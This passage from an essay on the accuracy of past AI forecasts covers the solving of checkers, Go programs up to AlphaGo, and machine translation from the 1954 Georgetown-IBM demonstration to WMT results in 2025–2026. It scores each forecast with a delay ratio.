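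Bellman knew that checkers was enormous. He cited a paper by Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, who had estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. At three choices every billionth of a second, this would take 10²¹ centuries. Working backwards avoids most of that work, because many paths lead to the same position and a computer needs to evaluate each position only once. Checkers has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, about 2 × 10¹⁹ times fewer than Samuel's number of choices, which may be why Bellman thought the rest would be easy. The University of St Andrews' *Prehistory of Chinook* traces the Alberta project that eventually solved checkers to Joe Culberson, who thought the 10⁴⁰ estimate was wrong and asked how large the game really was.

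### Meeting in the middle

Schaeffer's team avoided searching most of the positions by working from both ends of the game. They worked backward from the end to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and stored the results in databases compressed to 237 gigabytes. The Chessprogramming wiki traces this backward analysis to Bellman's 1965 paper. Other programs searched forward from the start until they reached positions in the databases. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces often disappear quickly and the two searches meet sooner than they would in chess.

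The forward search saves work because a proof can ignore many legal moves. To prove that Black can at least draw, the programs need to find only one good move for Black in each position, but they must answer every White reply. A similar search with the sides reversed proves that White can at least draw. In the best case, the number of positions to examine falls to about the square root of the total. Schaeffer and Lake calculated that a proof might therefore need as few as a billion of the 10¹⁸ positions, though identifying them was the hard part.

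The team used Chinook, its checkers-playing program, to guess which positions mattered. At first the proof software treated a position as won or lost if Chinook's evaluation put one side far enough ahead, which produced an outline of a proof that still depended on guesses. The software then repeatedly raised the lead it required and searched further wherever a position no longer qualified, until it had replaced every guess that mattered with a proven result. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million possible positions.

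Bellman's method thus supplied only the databases, which cover less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions. Finding the result from the starting position also required the forward search.

### What would have counted as solved

Researchers call a game *weakly solved* if they know a strategy that guarantees the best possible result from the starting position, and *strongly solved* if they know the result of every legal position. The Alberta team weakly solved checkers. If Bellman meant a strong solution, his forecast was still unfulfilled in 2023, when *Strongly solved Ostle*, a paper about another board game, described checkers as weakly solved. R would then be at least 5.8.

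The ratio of 4.2 is fairer than one based on this stricter reading, because Bellman's stated aim was to determine "optimal play for the entire game of checkers", and the 2007 proof includes a strategy that never loses from the starting position. The stricter reading does have some support, since Bellman's function f gives a value to every position and he wrote "completely decidable".

The ratio R would be lower if the milestone were beating the best human players instead of solving the game. In 1992, Chinook played for a man-machine world title against Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three tournament games since 1950. Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws. In their 1994 rematch, Tinsley resigned the match and the title after six draws because of ill health, so Chinook became champion without winning a game in the match. Tinsley died less than a year later. By 1996, Chinook was clearly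 stronger than any living player. R would be about 2.9 for the 1994 match and 3.1 for 1996.

These dates cannot resolve Bellman's forecast, because a program can become champion just by making fewer mistakes than its opponents. Schaeffer and Lake reported that in its latest 242 games against the strongest players, Chinook had lost one and drawn another from a losing position. They distinguished this "practical" solution from a proof. Without a proof, nobody could rule out that a perfect opponent would beat Chinook, or that one side had a forced win from the start. Bellman had predicted definite answers to these questions.

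### Samuel's program and the idle years

When Bellman made his forecast, many people believed that checkers was already solved. Samuel had begun programming the game in the early 1950s to study how machines could learn. In 1962, he had his program play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, because he wanted a good game to print in a book. The program won. IBM described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players", but he did not win the state title until 1966, and his results never reached master level.

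The game was also poor evidence of the program's strength. Chinook's analysis decades later showed that the position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king. The program later made a serious mistake, but Nealey missed his chance to draw. In a postal rematch the following year, he won one game and drew the other five. Samuel's program then lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship, in 1965 or 1966 depending on the source.

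These defeats attracted much less attention than the single win, which reporters had presented as a computer's victory over a master. Magazines and books were still calling computers unbeatable at checkers in the late 1970s. According to Schaeffer and Lake, Samuel apologised in his letters for the trouble this myth had caused and admitted that he did not know how to make the program good enough to challenge the world champion.

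In a passage from his book that the University of Alberta reprints, Schaeffer lists Bellman's forecast among examples of the "nonsense" that followed the Nealey game. This is unfair to Bellman, whose forecast depended on his own method. He called Samuel's program the most successful of its kind but did not claim that it had solved checkers.

The myth that Samuel had already solved checkers did more damage to research, as many researchers switched to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. A team at Duke University did work on checkers in the 1970s, but its program was built to play the game rather than solve it, and it lost a friendly match to the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in 1977. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had rejected his request for money to study checkers, the official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty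 years ago?"

The Alberta project started in June 1989, more than 24 years after Bellman's forecast, and paused from 1997 to 2001. People worked on the solution for only about 14 of the 42 years between the forecast and the solution. Simon blamed a lack of effort for the delay in computer chess, and the same excuse is much better documented for checkers. If only the working years counted, Bellman's forecast would have been too short by a factor of about 1.4.

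However, the idle years probably caused less of the delay than this suggests, because computers kept improving while nobody worked on the problem. Schaeffer suspended the project in 1997 because he thought the available machines were too slow and had too little memory, according to *IEEE Spectrum*. When he returned in 2001, his team recomputed the eight-piece databases in a month, so the calculations of the early 1990s had saved the later project only a month of computing. An earlier start might have produced better search methods sooner, but a team working in 1970 would have faced a far worse shortage of memory. The finished databases would have filled 237 one-gigabyte disks, which were still new and very expensive in the early 1990s, as Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) recalled in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*.

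Schaeffer also underestimated the problem at first. He told Scientific American, in *Computers Solve Checkers*, that when he began in 1989 with 16 megabytes of memory, he "naively thought" he could solve the game. In 1996, a year before the project stopped, he and Lake expected a proof in the near future. His team first gave a specific period in 2005, when they had just solved their first opening and estimated that roughly 50 would be needed. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues wrote in *Solving Checkers* that with enough resources they could solve the game within a year. They needed only 19 openings, but the work took nearly two years, so R is a little under 2.

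## Go forecasts from 1997 to 2015

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Most people who had forecast a date for such a win expected it later, and one forecast was about eighty years too late. Bellman had made the opposite error with checkers, which took four times as long to solve as he predicted.

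In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. The number needed to make a game even measures the gap in skill between the players.

This section treats Lee's defeat as the point when AI mastered Go, but two other matches could also mark it. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. But Fan held only the second of nine professional grades, and the Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell said the world champion was considerably stronger (Conn, 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*). In May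 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to that year. The three matches took place within twenty months, so the choice of match hardly changes the measured error of forecasts from the 1990s, though it matters for those made shortly before AlphaGo.

### Forecasts from the 1990s

Eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer" (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, 1997). His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months.

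The programs really were that weak, and Deep Blue's method offered little help. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess. The newspaper calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even after discarding most of the possibilities. Even then, it would have no simple way to tell who was winning. Chess programs can add up the value of the pieces, but in Go a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

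David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought a program had to play "smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves a turn. If progress depended on people writing down such patterns, a forecast of a century may not have seemed absurd.

The actual wait was 18.6 years, so the delay ratio R is 0.2. Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* repeated Hut's remark in January 2016 and concluded that the moment had come "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". It came about 81 years early, since more than 18 of Hut's hundred years had already passed.

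David Levy, who had won his chess bet in 1978, was less pessimistic than Hut. He recalled in HuffPost that he had been saying since about 1994 that a program would reach world-champion level in 2035 "or thereabouts". His reasons included the number of moves and the difficulty of learning from experts. Strong players would say that one side had "better shape" but could not explain or measure it, so programmers could not turn it into rules. Counting from 1994, R is about 0.5, but that date comes from Levy's memory, which was unreliable about his chess forecasts. If he was still naming 2035 at the start of 2015, R for that later forecast is about 0.06.

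Other people in 1997 came much closer. On 20 August, Hal Finney reported in an online discussion of computers and games that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Their median date was therefore earlier than 2020, so R is at least 0.8. They made this estimate within a month of Hut's interview, when they had the same weak programs to judge by.

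The same year, Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan, the rank of a strong amateur. John Tromp, a researcher of about that strength, thought the answers were too optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted, according to computer-go.info. Tromp won the match in December 2010 by four games to none. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he lost a rematch to a different program, Zen, by three games to one in January 2012. Cook had missed the deadline by about a year, and his R is 1.1.

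### Hsu's plan for brute force

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, made the most detailed forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he recalled that Simon's chess forecast had taken four times as long as expected to come true. He believed that a Go machine of world-champion level could be built within ten years using the same brute-force method as Deep Blue. That October, the best programs still could not beat good human players. AlphaGo beat Lee 8.4 years later, so R is 0.8. Hsu's forecast was correct, since he gave ten years as an upper limit.

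His reasoning began with the number of moves. Alpha-beta search, which Deep Blue used, cuts the effective number of choices at each turn to about its square root. Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning, in which the program imagines giving up its turn. If its position is still good after the opponent has moved twice in a row, it stops examining that line. He estimated that the two methods together reduce the choices to about the fourth root. With m moves per turn and a search d plies deep, the number of positions is then about

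m^(d/4)

For 200 moves per turn and a depth of 12 plies, this gives 200³, or 8 million positions. A chess program with 38 moves per turn and alpha-beta alone would examine 38⁶, or about 3 billion, at the same depth. By this estimate, the large board was no longer the main obstacle.

Judging the positions was harder. Hsu thought that deciding whether one group of stones would live might require searching another 1,000 to 1 million positions, and a board could easily have more than ten such groups. But fights in Go are usually local. A program could store the result of one fight and reuse it until a nearby move changed the situation. If this worked, judging a whole position might require searching no more than a million extra positions.

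Hsu expected better hardware to handle the extra computation. He expected one modern chip to run 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, a machine with 480 such chips to be about 100 times faster again, and ten years of progress to add a third factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

He wrote that Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling, "won't play a significant role" in beating the best players (quoted in the 2014 blog post *The Mystery of Go*). A reply to his article, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, said Monte Carlo methods were obviously the most promising direction.

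### Monte Carlo tree search

By then a Monte Carlo method had already restarted progress in Go. In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom entered his program Crazy Stone in tournaments using a new method, Monte Carlo tree search. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related algorithm the same year. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team had solved checkers, and his Alberta colleagues Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto explain the method in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. In its simplest form, a program repeats four steps:

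1. From the current position, it follows moves it has already explored until it reaches the edge of its search tree.
2. It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path, and forgets the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The program estimates a move's value as the share of simulated games won after playing it. If one move leads to wins in 73% of the simulations and another in 54%, the first is probably better. The program must divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. At the end it normally plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 simulations is more reliable evidence than 7 wins in 10.

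The program plays each simulated game to the end, where the rules determine the winner, so it never has to judge an unfinished position, which chess-style programs had failed to do well. Random moves make for terrible Go, but a position that wins more often under random play is usually also better for a good player. Later programs used some knowledge of the game to make the simulated moves less random.

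The method also let programmers benefit from faster computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had done little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. With the new method, a faster machine could simulate more games and play better, and many processors could share the work. Hsu wanted a method that would turn computing power into playing strength, as search had in chess, but he dismissed this one, which was already doing so.

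### Networks that suggest moves and judge positions

The second change was the use of neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units that learn from examples. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a network that had learned from professional games. It beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86% of games without looking ahead, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Seven months earlier, a reader of *The Mystery of Go* had asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning from the results of one's own actions), the combination AlphaGo later used. The reader wondered how such a program would play but did not expect it to match the best.

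DeepMind's team first trained a *policy network* to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions. It chose the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous system. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The team also trained a *value network* to estimate who will win from a given position. When they trained it on complete games between people, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions. They therefore trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

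AlphaGo combined both networks with Monte Carlo tree search. In simplified form, at each point in the tree it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, N is the number of those simulations, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant. At first P matters most, so the search starts with moves an expert might play. As N grows, the last term shrinks and the results take over. When it reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game.

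Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had planned for a million times as many as Deep Blue, so he overestimated the necessary search by a factor of roughly a billion. He expected raw speed to win at Go, but AlphaGo won by choosing its moves selectively and judging positions well. Simon had made the opposite mistake about chess, expecting human-like selection to win when raw speed did. Hsu's date was nearly right, but it should count for little as evidence that his reasoning was sound, because DeepMind reached the goal without building anything like his machine.

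### Extrapolating the ranks

By 2012 anyone could have extrapolated progress in Go as Levy had in chess, using handicap stones instead of rating points. Amateur Go ranks count down from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. One rank is worth about one handicap stone.

Zen's rank on KGS, a popular Go server, was 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012. On computer-go.info's scale, the strongest professionals are equal to an amateur 9 dan, because professional grades are only a third of a stone apart. This put Zen about four stones behind them. Its win against one of the world's best players in March 2012, with a four-stone handicap, supported this estimate. Some players thought server ranks were too high and that Zen was about 3 dan by European standards, which would make the gap six stones.

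If programs were five stones behind and gained one a year, they would catch up in 2017. As a forecast made in early 2012, this has an R of 0.8. The yearly gain is also uncertain. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played at about 6 kyu, ten ranks below Zen's rank in 2012. That is a gain of 0.7 stones a year, which would put the date at 2019. Zen's own gain of four ranks in three years would put it in late 2015. All three dates are earlier than Coulom's or Levy's.

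Still, the extrapolation did well partly because two departures from the trend roughly cancelled out. Progress slowed after 2012. Crazy Stone beat professionals with four-stone handicaps in 2013 and 2014, no better than Zen had done in 2012. DeepMind then made a large jump. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when giving it a four-stone handicap, so its best-known rival was more than four stones behind. Without DeepMind, other programs improving at the old pace would have needed over four years to close that gap, reaching AlphaGo's 2015 level in about 2020.

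Those programs improved quickly afterwards. In mid-2016 Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, according to Uberdude in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. In July 2017 Zen and another program, CGI, each beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun 2–0 without a handicap, according to computer-go.info. These results may not count as a second success for the extrapolation, because DeepMind had published AlphaGo's design in January 2016 and its rivals could learn from it.

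### Whether experts were ten years out

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". Two of the three works they cited were surveys, by Schaeffer in 2000 and Müller in 2002, and both were more than ten years old by the time AlphaGo existed. By 2014 Schaeffer had changed his mind. He told IEEE Spectrum that ten years earlier he had not expected a program to beat the best players in his lifetime, but he now found it plausible that this would happen soon.

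The third work was a 2014 *Wired* article. Crazy Stone had just beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, and the reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. R is 0.2 against either the Lee match or the Fan match, and the Fan match fits the question better.

Coulom gave no reason for his ten-year figure in the published exchange, but caution was understandable. Programs had made little progress in the previous year, and programmers thought that better code would matter more than faster machines. Still, gaining four stones at the earlier pace would have taken four years, so his forecast assumed that progress would stay slow.

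Other writers turned this one guess into a general opinion. Big Think summarised the *Wired* article with the words "Experts predict", and Conn wrote that most AI researchers had expected the wait to be close to a decade, but nobody had surveyed them. Some were surprised. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that he had thought it would take another five to ten years. But people reconstruct such expectations after the event, and neither Rossi nor Diamond had published a dated forecast.

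The nearest thing to a survey was a show of hands in June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. A moderator asked the audience how long it would take computers to master Go, counting down from 90 years in steps of ten. Only one man kept his hand up for less than ten years, and people laughed. Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle, had just warned them against optimism. He described a similar poll at a computer chess championship in about 1980, in which everyone but him had been too optimistic. His own forecast for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. The moderator's question was confusing, since "ten years" could mean either about ten or at most ten. The poll shows that many eminent computer scientists were too cautious, but few of them worked on Go.

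People who followed the programs more closely often gave earlier dates. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which gives an R of about 1.2. The same year, in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma asked when programs would gain their next rank, and another player guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away, which gives an R of about 0.5.

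In January 2015 Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, asked Michael Bowling how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, whose team had just essentially solved a form of two-player poker, predicted five years at most. Brundage reported this only after the Fan match, while arguing that the result was less sudden than people claimed, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand. He also recalled that specialists in game AI had agreed, about a year before the match, that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Levy made a similar point when he admitted his error, saying he had not foreseen that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, would take on Go.

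| Forecast | Made | Forecast wait (years) | R (Fan, 2015) | R (Lee, 2016) | R (Ke, 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | about 1994 | about 41 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hut | July 1997 | 100 or more | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hsu | October 2007 | 10 at most | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Trend in ranks | early 2012 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Coulom | March 2014 | about 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
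| Bowling | January 2015 | 5 at most | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Bowling's and Coulom's forecasts both have an R of 0.2 for the Lee match, but only Coulom's was wrong. Bowling gave the longest time he thought it could take, and AlphaGo won well within that limit. Coulom roughly estimated how long it would take, and his estimate was eight years too long.

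## The 1954 forecast of machine translation in three to five years

On 7 January 1954 a computer at IBM's New York headquarters translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machines might be translating in "important functional areas of several languages". The five-year forecast set a deadline of January 1959. Between 1963 and 1977, programs came into regular use for rough or very narrow translation, which gives a delay ratio R of about 2 to 5. Services that could translate almost any kind of text took more than fifty years, so their R is above 10.

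### Six rules and 250 words

Dostert had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. According to the historian John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, he arrived at the field's first conference in June 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. IBM provided its 701 computer and a programmer, and Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules.

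The computer's dictionary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings. IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) explains how the six rules worked. Dictionary entries carried numbered tags, and each rule specified what the computer did when it reached a certain tag. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". When the computer reached the tag for *o*, it looked back for one of two other tags and chose "about" if it found tag 241 or "of" if it found tag 242. *Nauka*, "science", carried tag 242, so *nauka o* became "science of". Other rules swapped two words, left a word out or put one in.

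Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Garvin later listed 49 of them, many of which repeated the verbs "prepare," "obtain," "produce" and "determine." The linguists had chosen the sentences, the dictionary and the rules to fit one another, so the computer had nothing unexpected to translate.

Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and stressed that a machine could not yet translate a whole book. But he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 dictionary entries, whereas his estimate allowed one for every 200, almost five times as many. Later rules would probably cover fewer words than the first six, because Garvin and Dostert had started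 with the rules that had the broadest effect, according to IBM.

Newspapers made clear how limited the experiment was, according to Hutchins, but they also repeated predictions of rapid progress. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages "with equal aplomb" within a few years. In the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) reported that IBM would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Dostert also predicted that machines would be able to read printed Russian in three to five years, so that nobody would have to punch the text onto cards, according to Ubell (1954) in the *New York Herald Tribune*. In April 1959, three months after the five years had passed, the best estimates were that a reliable print reader was still five years away.

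### Why the method did not scale

The need for a larger dictionary was the easiest problem to foresee. Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, estimated that a mechanical German dictionary would need between one and two million entries because it had to include every form of every word. This was a storage problem that engineers could expect to solve.

Adding rules was harder because a new rule could interfere with the old ones. Six rules make 15 pairs that might conflict, while 100 rules make 4,950. The linguists could check every case by hand with six rules and a few dozen known sentences, but not with 100 rules and sentences they had not seen.

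A larger vocabulary also included more words with several meanings. In 1966 a US government committee published samples from four programs that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One program printed every possible meaning when it could not resolve an ambiguous word, so wheat and peas were followed by "onion/bow", and the article ended with the countries of the "world/peace". Another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". It also translated serotonin as "gray-fineness", apparently by splitting an unfamiliar word into familiar Russian parts. A third translated the Russian for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets".

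A special dictionary for biology would have corrected most of these mistakes. Dostert had proposed a separate dictionary for each technical subject. But Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who had organised the 1952 conference, argued that some ambiguities would remain however good the dictionaries became.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a passage where little John has just found his toy box after looking for it. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose.

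Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Grammar does not help, since both meanings are nouns. A rule based on related words nearby also fails. Bar-Hillel pointed out that such a rule might correctly choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could make a computer choose correctly in the toy-box passage, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

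Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the computer the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because it would require a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. According to Macklovitch (1995), the pen example requires both knowledge of sizes and the ability to reason about them.

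Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occurred, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he concluded that they would sometimes occur, so a machine could match a qualified translator only if a person corrected its output. He attached this argument to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), in which he went further and called fully automatic, high-quality translation unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

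Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept expecting success soon. Suppose the 20 words in a Russian sentence have two possible translations each on average, giving tens of thousands of possible versions. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves four with three choices each, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain. The program seems to have done nearly all of the work, but it has settled the easy words, and he expected the last 20% of the problem to take many times the effort of the first 80%. This is close to the first-step fallacy, except that the early success was large.

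### The ALPAC report

In 1964, after funding about a decade of research, US government agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the results. The committee defined machine translation as useful translation without human editing. ALPAC (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". When Georgetown's project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, and the process cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation.

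The committee also cited a test in which people read the same Russian documents in human translation, raw machine translation and machine translation that an editor had corrected. The figures below compare each machine version with the human one.

| Text and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
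| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Raw output was therefore poor but still useful. Whether it was worth having depended on how many people would read it. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) imagined 100 scientists who each need six minutes to read a page translated by a human and twelve to read the machine's version. Together they lose ten hours, while the machine saves a translator only two. At the 21% slowdown found in the reading test, they would lose just over two hours, about what the machine saves, but they would still understand less of what they read.

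ALPAC observed that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were more readable than the output of ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considered this comparison unfair because it set a demonstration built for a few sentences against programs translating an article that nobody had prepared for them. He is right that the comparison cannot show whether the programs had improved, but it is still good evidence about Dostert's forecast because it shows how little the 1954 sentences had revealed about ordinary text.

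The report ended most American funding for about twenty years. As with chess and checkers, some of the delay may therefore reflect a lack of effort. But the forecast had failed nearly eight years earlier, when research was growing quickly. Bar-Hillel estimated that the equivalent of about three full-time researchers worked on machine translation in 1952 and between 200 and 250 at the end of 1958.

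### Scoring Dostert's forecast

Dostert's wording makes the forecast hard to score. "Important functional areas" could mean chemistry papers or weather bulletins, and he did not say how good the translations had to be. The table uses his five-year figure. Using the three-year figure would make every ratio two-thirds higher.

| Candidate finish line | Date | Actual wait (years) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
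| Georgetown's program in use at Euratom in Italy | 1963 | about 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Systran in use at the US Air Force | 1970 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| METEO translates Canadian weather forecasts | 1977 | 23.4 | 4.7 |
| Google's free web service | April 2006 | 52.3 | 10.5 |
| Google's neural translation | September 2016 | 62.7 | 12.5 |

The earliest date is too generous. Euratom, the European nuclear research body, used the Georgetown program regularly, but the program translated only from Russian to English, left many Russian words untranslated, and produced the "maritime piglets".

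Systran is a better candidate. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, developed it, and Air Force analysts used its unedited output to get the gist of Russian documents. In 1976 the European Commission acquired a version for English and French, so by then the same family of programs handled more than one language pair.

METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French for the Canadian government. Forecasters write in short, repetitive phrases with a small vocabulary, so words with several meanings rarely cause problems. METEO passed sentences it could not analyse to a human translator. Dostert had expected this kind of success to come first, in one subject with its own dictionary, but it took 23 years and covered only weather.

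R is therefore about 3 to 5 if the forecast meant practical use in limited areas. The phrase "several languages" supports the upper half of that range, since only Russian to English was in regular use in 1970. Dostert's wording is so vague that his forecast would get no single ratio under the rule this comparison applies to the 1957 music and psychology forecasts. The range is still useful because even its lower end is well above 1.

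R is much higher if the forecast meant translation of any ordinary text, as newspaper readers in 1954 probably understood it. The website AltaVista offered free Systran translations from December 1997, which gives an R of 8.8, though the program still depended on dictionaries and rules written by people. Google's 2006 service instead learned from large collections of existing translations, at first between Arabic and English. It estimated which words and phrases usually correspond and which word sequences are likely in the target language. In 2016 Google began to replace this method with neural networks that process the whole sentence.

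### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

Neither Google service was as good as a professional translator, so a strict reader could date success even later. The best evidence comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which tests systems on new texts every year. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems, and professional annotators marked translation errors for about half of the language pairs.

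The organisers sort the results into groups whose scores are too close to separate reliably. In 2025 the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine did clearly better than the human translator. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations had been in the top group in seven of 11 pairs a year earlier. The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the drop from 64% to 40% is only a rough measure of progress. If the 2025 result counts as mastery, the actual wait was almost 72 years and R is 14.4.

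The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other models in 14 language pairs. It is a general-purpose language model, not a dedicated translation program. Dranch (2025) notes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task.

These comparisons do not show that machines translate better than the best professionals, since a human translation can lose because the translator was hurried or mediocre. The 2025 tests also covered only 28 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and every text was originally in English, Czech or Japanese. Systems that learn from text have much less material in languages that people seldom write.

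Even in well-covered languages, the best systems had trouble with slang, misspelling, complicated sentences, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In a separate test on finance, systems that were nearly perfect on single sentences did worse on whole documents.

Literary texts were the easiest. This would have surprised Bar-Hillel, who had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature, according to Time's *Translation Trouble*. But the result is weak evidence about great novels, because the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The organisers had also chosen the hardest news, speech and social media texts, and had too little literary material to do the same.

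By 2026 it had become harder to compare machine translation with human translation, because people were using machines to translate. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations in that year's data would be machine output, either corrected by people or selected and checked by software. The organisers also planned to have people judge competing translations side by side.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives one automatic ranking of the 2026 entries. Across 21 language pairs, large general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 were consistently near the top and small open models near the bottom. The ranking also included human entries, but its makers warned that an automatic judge may penalise the freer choices of a person who translates from scratch. Automatic scores had already been misleading in 2025, when they put one system first in all but one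 language pair and human judges then rated it considerably lower than the best.

### Whether Bar-Hillel was wrong

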